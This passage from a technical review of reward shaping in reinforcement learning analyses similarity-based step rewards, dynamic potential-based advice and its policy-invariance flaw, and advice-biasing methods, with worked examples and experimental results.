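where M is the number of matching elements in the two versions of the step and T is their combined length. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the model can develop its own way of thinking. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

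Here the reward is the similarity itself. The model cannot keep collecting it by looping, because each training example covers a single step that starts from the expert's work. But the reward still favours matching the expert's wording over being correct. If the expert writes "3x = 12", a character-by-character comparison gives the wrong equation "3x = 15" a score of 0.86, and the correct and more useful "x = 4" a score of 0.67.

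The method nevertheless helped a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which trained on about 1,000 problems:

| Training | Average score on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Copying the expert's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Reward for correct final answers | 24.5% |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9% |
| Similarity to each step | 27.6% |
| Similarity to each step, then reward for correct final answers | 28.3% |

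The gains are modest, and they depend on discarding problems for which all of the model's attempts got similar rewards. Without this filter, step-by-step similarity scored only 24.7%. The effect was larger in software engineering, where the model learned from 5,000 expert recordings. Given the right files, it fixed 14.8% of the problems in a standard test, up from 5.8% before training.

A potential difference could not replace the similarity reward in this stage, because the stage has no task reward and a potential alone cannot define a task. The later stage does have a task reward, given for correct final answers. Potential-based shaping could be added there, with similarity to the expert's steps as the potential. A model that found a better solution than the expert's would then not be penalized for it.

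## Learning a second value function from expert advice

An expert can often state advice as a rule about actions, such as pushing the cart in Cart Pole in the direction the pole leans. A fixed potential can score those actions, but the shaping reward loses much of the advice. Suppose the expert recommends an action in each of two neighbouring states, and both state-action pairs get a potential of 1. The shaping reward for moving from one pair to the other is then zero without discounting and slightly negative with it, even though the agent followed the expert both times.

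The biased greedy rule makes up for this, but an agent that ranks actions by its learned values alone loses the advice. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to give such an agent the full advice as a shaping reward. They claimed that the method would not change the optimal policy, but in 2020 Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that it can.

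### Finding a potential that reproduces the advice

The method, dynamic potential-based advice, starts from the reward that the expert would like the agent to get. Call this advice reward A(s, a). It might be 1 for recommended actions and 0 for all others. The program needs a potential whose shaping reward equals A:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

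This is the equation for a Q-value in a task whose reward is −A. The program can therefore learn Φ as a second value function, alongside the one for the task, using Sarsa:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here β is the second function's learning rate, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. After each update, the agent receives the shaping reward γΦ_new(s′, a′) − Φ_old(s, a).

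For example, if the agent follows the advice forever at γ = 0.9, Φ converges to −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. The shaping reward for each step is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which equals the advice reward. If the next state or action is random, the shaping reward for a single step can be more or less than A, but its average is still A.

The shaping reward matches the advice only once the second value function, Φ, has converged, so Φ should learn faster than the main value function. Harutyunyan and colleagues decreased the main learning rate during training and kept Φ's learning rate, β, constant.

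They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid, where the agent had to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right and got an advice reward of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over time, because it found a way to keep collecting advice without reaching the goal. An agent using dynamic potential-based advice learned much faster than one without advice. In Cart Pole, the method beat the direct advice reward, a fixed potential equal to the advice, and a potential based on the pole's angle. The description of this test doesn't mention the biased greedy rule, and the agent with the fixed potential would have been at a disadvantage if the rule wasn't used.

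### Carrying expert behaviour to new states

The advice reward can come from a complete policy. *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) reuses a policy learned in one task to speed up learning in another. A mapping translates each state and action in the new task into the old task's terms, and the advice reward is the probability that the old policy would take the translated action in the translated state. This probability is always 0 or 1 if the old policy never chooses at random.

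In Mario, for example, the old policy came from a level without enemies. The mapping drops the two variables for the nearest enemy's position, so the old policy can give advice in states that did not exist in its own task. In a Mountain Car task with a second horizontal dimension, the old policy can apply to movement along either axis, so the program averages the two resulting advice rewards.

Brys and colleagues compared this with probabilistic policy reuse, in which the agent follows the old policy's actions with a probability that falls to zero over time. They transferred both an early policy and one that had trained for longer, with 100 trials per test:

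| New task | Early policy | Longer-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car with an extra dimension | Shaping helped, reuse did worse than no transfer | Reuse started well but then got worse for a while, shaping improved learning more steadily |
| Cart Pole with a pole ten times heavier | Both helped, shaping much more | Reuse was ahead for about 600 episodes |
| Mario with enemies | Both helped about equally | Reuse started better, shaping finished higher |

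Shaping starts slowly because the agent has to try an action before the shaping reward can affect its value. But shaping handled weak advice better, probably because the agent's values always combined the old policy with rewards from the new task.

The researchers also tried using the old policy's probabilities as a fixed potential and found that it worked less well, but they left out those results. They don't say whether that agent used the biased greedy rule, so the comparison may be unfair to fixed potentials.

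Dynamic IRL Shaping, which Suay and colleagues tested in the maze and in Mario, uses the reward inferred from demonstrations as A. The static method uses that reward directly as the potential, so it scores each state in isolation. The second value function also accounts for where the agent goes next, so information about the expert's preferred states spreads to the states that lead to them.

Suay and colleagues suggest that this made the dynamic method better than the static one in Mario, and that the maze was too simple for the second function to help. Another possible explanation is their choice of learning rates. The theory requires the second function to learn faster than the main one, but in the maze its rate was a fifth of the main function's. In Mario, it was at least five times the main function's.

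### Why starting at zero is not enough

With a fixed action potential, the agent has to add Φ to its learned values. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that a changing potential only requires adding its initial value, Φ₀. If Φ started at zero everywhere, the agent would have nothing to add and could use the plain greedy rule.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in this argument. The shaping rewards do telescope, but the sum starts when the agent takes the action in question, not at the beginning of training. For an action at time t, it leaves −Φₜ(s, a), so

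Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

The initial potential is the right correction only for the agent's first action. After that, Φₜ includes what the agent has learned about the advice, and its value differs between actions. To recover the best policy for the task, the agent must choose the action with the highest Q′ + Φₜ.

Once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals the advice reward on average. The agent is then in the same position as one that receives the advice directly, so it can gain reward by repeating the same loops.

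This may not have shown up in the original grid test because Φ changes slowly. If the agent keeps pushing right against the right-hand wall under the test's settings (γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1), the first push lowers Φ from 0 to −0.1, so the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.099. The shaping reward becomes positive only after about 95 pushes in the same place, and would eventually reach +1. An agent that finds the goal first may never learn that pushing against the wall is rewarded. The advice in both original tests was also good, so following it rarely conflicted with the task.

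Behboudian and colleagues tested the original method with bad advice in a 2 × 2 grid. The agent got a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an advice reward of 1 for moves away from it. The discount factor was 0.3, and both value functions started at zero. Over 50 runs, the agents did not converge to the optimal policy. Raising the initial rate of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50% didn't help.

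If the start and the goal are in opposite corners, the calculation is short. From a square next to the goal, the agent can finish and get 1. It can also step back to the start, collect an advice reward of 1, return, and repeat this forever. That is worth

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.09) = 1.10

| Action next to the goal | Learned value Q′ | Potential Φ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
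| Step back, then repeat | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

The agent chooses the loop under the original method and the goal under the corrected rule. In the experiment, agents using the corrected rule converged to the optimal policy despite the bad advice.

The proof of the correction compares values for a fixed policy, but the second value function depends on a policy that changes during training. Bahrpeyma cautions that a potential that depends on the agent's current policy or value estimates does not automatically guarantee policy invariance in the original task. The result in the small grid supports the correction but doesn't prove convergence in general.

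### Why the correction slows learning

When Behboudian and colleagues gave the corrected agent good advice in the same small grid, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They explain that positive advice keeps lowering Φ. When the agent chooses an action, it adds the latest Φ, which is more negative than the value the shaping reward used earlier, and the difference counts against the recommended action.

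The first few updates show the effect. Suppose both functions start at zero, the main learning rate is 0.2, β is 0.1, and the agent takes a recommended action that brings no task reward. For simplicity, suppose the next state's values stay at zero.

| Times tried | Learned value Q′ | Potential Φ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.17 |

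After one try, the recommended action ranks below all untried actions, which still have a value of 0. If the agent kept trying it, the sum would fall to about −0.27 after six tries and then slowly return to zero.

Writing U for the sum Q′ + Φ makes the cause clear. Adding the two updates together gives

U(s, a) ← U(s, a) + α [ r + γU(s′, a′) − U(s, a) ] + β [ −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

The first bracket is what an ordinary Sarsa agent learns from the task reward. The second is the advice function's error, which is negative while the program is learning positive advice. The corrected agent is therefore an ordinary agent with a temporary penalty for doing what the expert recommends. Once Φ converges, the penalty averages zero and the advice no longer has any effect.

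If the program learned Φ from +A instead of −A, this term would be a temporary bonus. Behboudian and colleagues did not test that variant. They removed the advice from the reward altogether.

### Biasing actions and leaving the reward alone

Their alternative is policy invariant explicit shaping. The program learns the main Q-function from the task reward only, with no shaping reward. It learns the second value function from the advice, this time with a positive sign, so that a high Φ means that an action leads to a lot of future advice reward. When the agent acts greedily, it chooses the action with the highest

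Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 50, it is 0.5 in the 26th episode and 0 from the 51st. From then on, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa agent that starts with Q-values learned from advised experience, so it converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Sarsa, including enough exploration.

Because Φ is a value function, it can give value to actions that the advice doesn't reward directly. Suppose the advice reward is similarity to the demonstrations and γ = 0.9. Staying on demonstrated state-action pairs forever is worth 10, so an action that leads back to them would be worth 9, even if the expert never took it in any similar state. The fixed Gaussian potential for that action could be zero.

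Because of this reach, the scale of the advice reward also matters. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a bias of up to 10 can outweigh it until ξ falls below 0.1, near the end of the schedule. A demonstrated pause could hold the agent in place for most of the advised episodes, so the designer would need to reduce the advice reward or shorten the schedule. Behboudian and colleagues tested only hand-written advice, so it is still unclear how well the method works with recorded demonstrations.

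In the 2 × 2 grid, agents with policy invariant explicit shaping found the optimal policy even with bad advice. Good advice sped up learning only slightly, since the task takes few episodes to learn. The gains were clearer in the 20 × 20 grid and Cart Pole, where these agents learned faster than agents using plain Sarsa or the corrected version of dynamic potential-based advice. These comparisons used averages over 50 runs in the grid and 30 in Cart Pole.

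The best schedule depended on the task and the quality of the advice:

| Task | Advice | Best C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | Bad | 5 |
| 2 × 2 grid | Good | 50 |
| 20 × 20 grid | Good | 100 |
| Cart Pole | Good | 200 |

The researchers chose each value of C by comparing complete learning curves. A designer with new advice doesn't know in advance whether it is good, and a schedule that suits good advice would prolong the harm from bad advice. The researchers also didn't test bad advice on the larger tasks, so the harm from choosing the wrong C there is unknown.

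### Letting the agent decide when to drop the expert

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either the main Q-function or the advice function for the whole episode, and the program records the task return. This is a two-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between two options with unknown average payoffs.

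Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average return doesn't change. Here, the main Q-function starts out useless and improves with training, while the advice may give moderate returns immediately. A method that favours the option with the better past average can therefore keep following mediocre advice for a long time.

Satsangi and Behboudian propose three rules:

- The lazy rule picks each option half the time. Once the advice has a lower average return than the main function, the program drops it permanently.
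- The racing rule also picks each option half the time, but it uses a small neural network to predict future returns. It drops the advice only when an optimistic estimate for the advice is below a pessimistic one for the main function.
- The upper-confidence rule always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate, so it can use good advice in more than half of the episodes.

The network can only predict returns that stay level or rise with further use. In a simplified test, one option had a constant average return of 0.5, while the other's return started at 0 and rose by 0.01 per use to a fixed maximum. The upper-confidence rule found the better option for all four maximums, from 0.05 to 0.95. A standard rule that mostly picks the option with the best past average favored the constant option even when the other would eventually have returned more.

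The most informative test used a 20 × 20 grid with a goal worth 100 and an easier exit worth 5, and the advice led to the easier exit. With the standard rule, the agent kept following the advice. With the upper-confidence rule, it learned the optimal policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and with the racing rule it took longer. When the advice pointed directly away from the goal, the agent stopped following it at once with the lazy rule and recovered after a short distraction with the other two. All three rules sped up learning when the advice was good.

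They also used DQN in Cart Pole, where the agent received an advice reward of 0.1 for choosing the same action as an already trained agent. The upper-confidence rule learned fastest. They tested only this rule in the video game Pong, the only task with images, and it needed fewer episodes than DQN without advice.

The theory behind the two network-based rules is weaker than these results. It assumes that using one option doesn't affect the other's returns, but advice can speed up learning only if the experience it produces improves the main Q-function. The confidence bounds also treat successive network predictions as independent, although the networks train on overlapping data. Each choice also applies to a whole episode, so the agent can't follow an expert in one part of a task and ignore that expert in another. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest making the choice at every step instead.

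### Which guarantees the flaw affects

The flaw invalidates the policy-invariance claim for dynamic potential-based advice with the plain greedy rule, and for the methods that rely on it. It also removes an advantage that Brys and colleagues claimed for policy transfer by shaping, which was that it needed no special measures to converge, whereas policy reuse has to phase out the old policy. In their Mountain Car task, each step gives a reward of −1 and the advice reward can be as high as 1, with no discounting. Once Φ has converged, a 200-step route that follows the advice fully has a total reward of 0, while a 100-step route that ignores it gets −100, so the agent would prefer the slower route. The measured gains in learning speed are still valid, but they don't show that the agents would have learned optimal policies.

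Dynamic IRL Shaping has the same problem. With the plain greedy rule, the inferred reward can permanently change which policy is best, contrary to Suay and colleagues' argument that policy invariance would let the agent eventually overcome poor demonstrations. Their static method is unaffected because it uses a fixed potential over states.

Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for potentials that change over time also still holds, because it applies only to potentials that depend on the state alone, and these never change the ranking of actions within a state.

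The fixed Gaussian potential of similarity-based shaping isn't affected either. Its current value always equals its initial value, so the biased greedy rule remains the right correction. If a designer adds demonstrations during training, they can only raise this potential, so they don't cause the penalty that slowed the corrected method.
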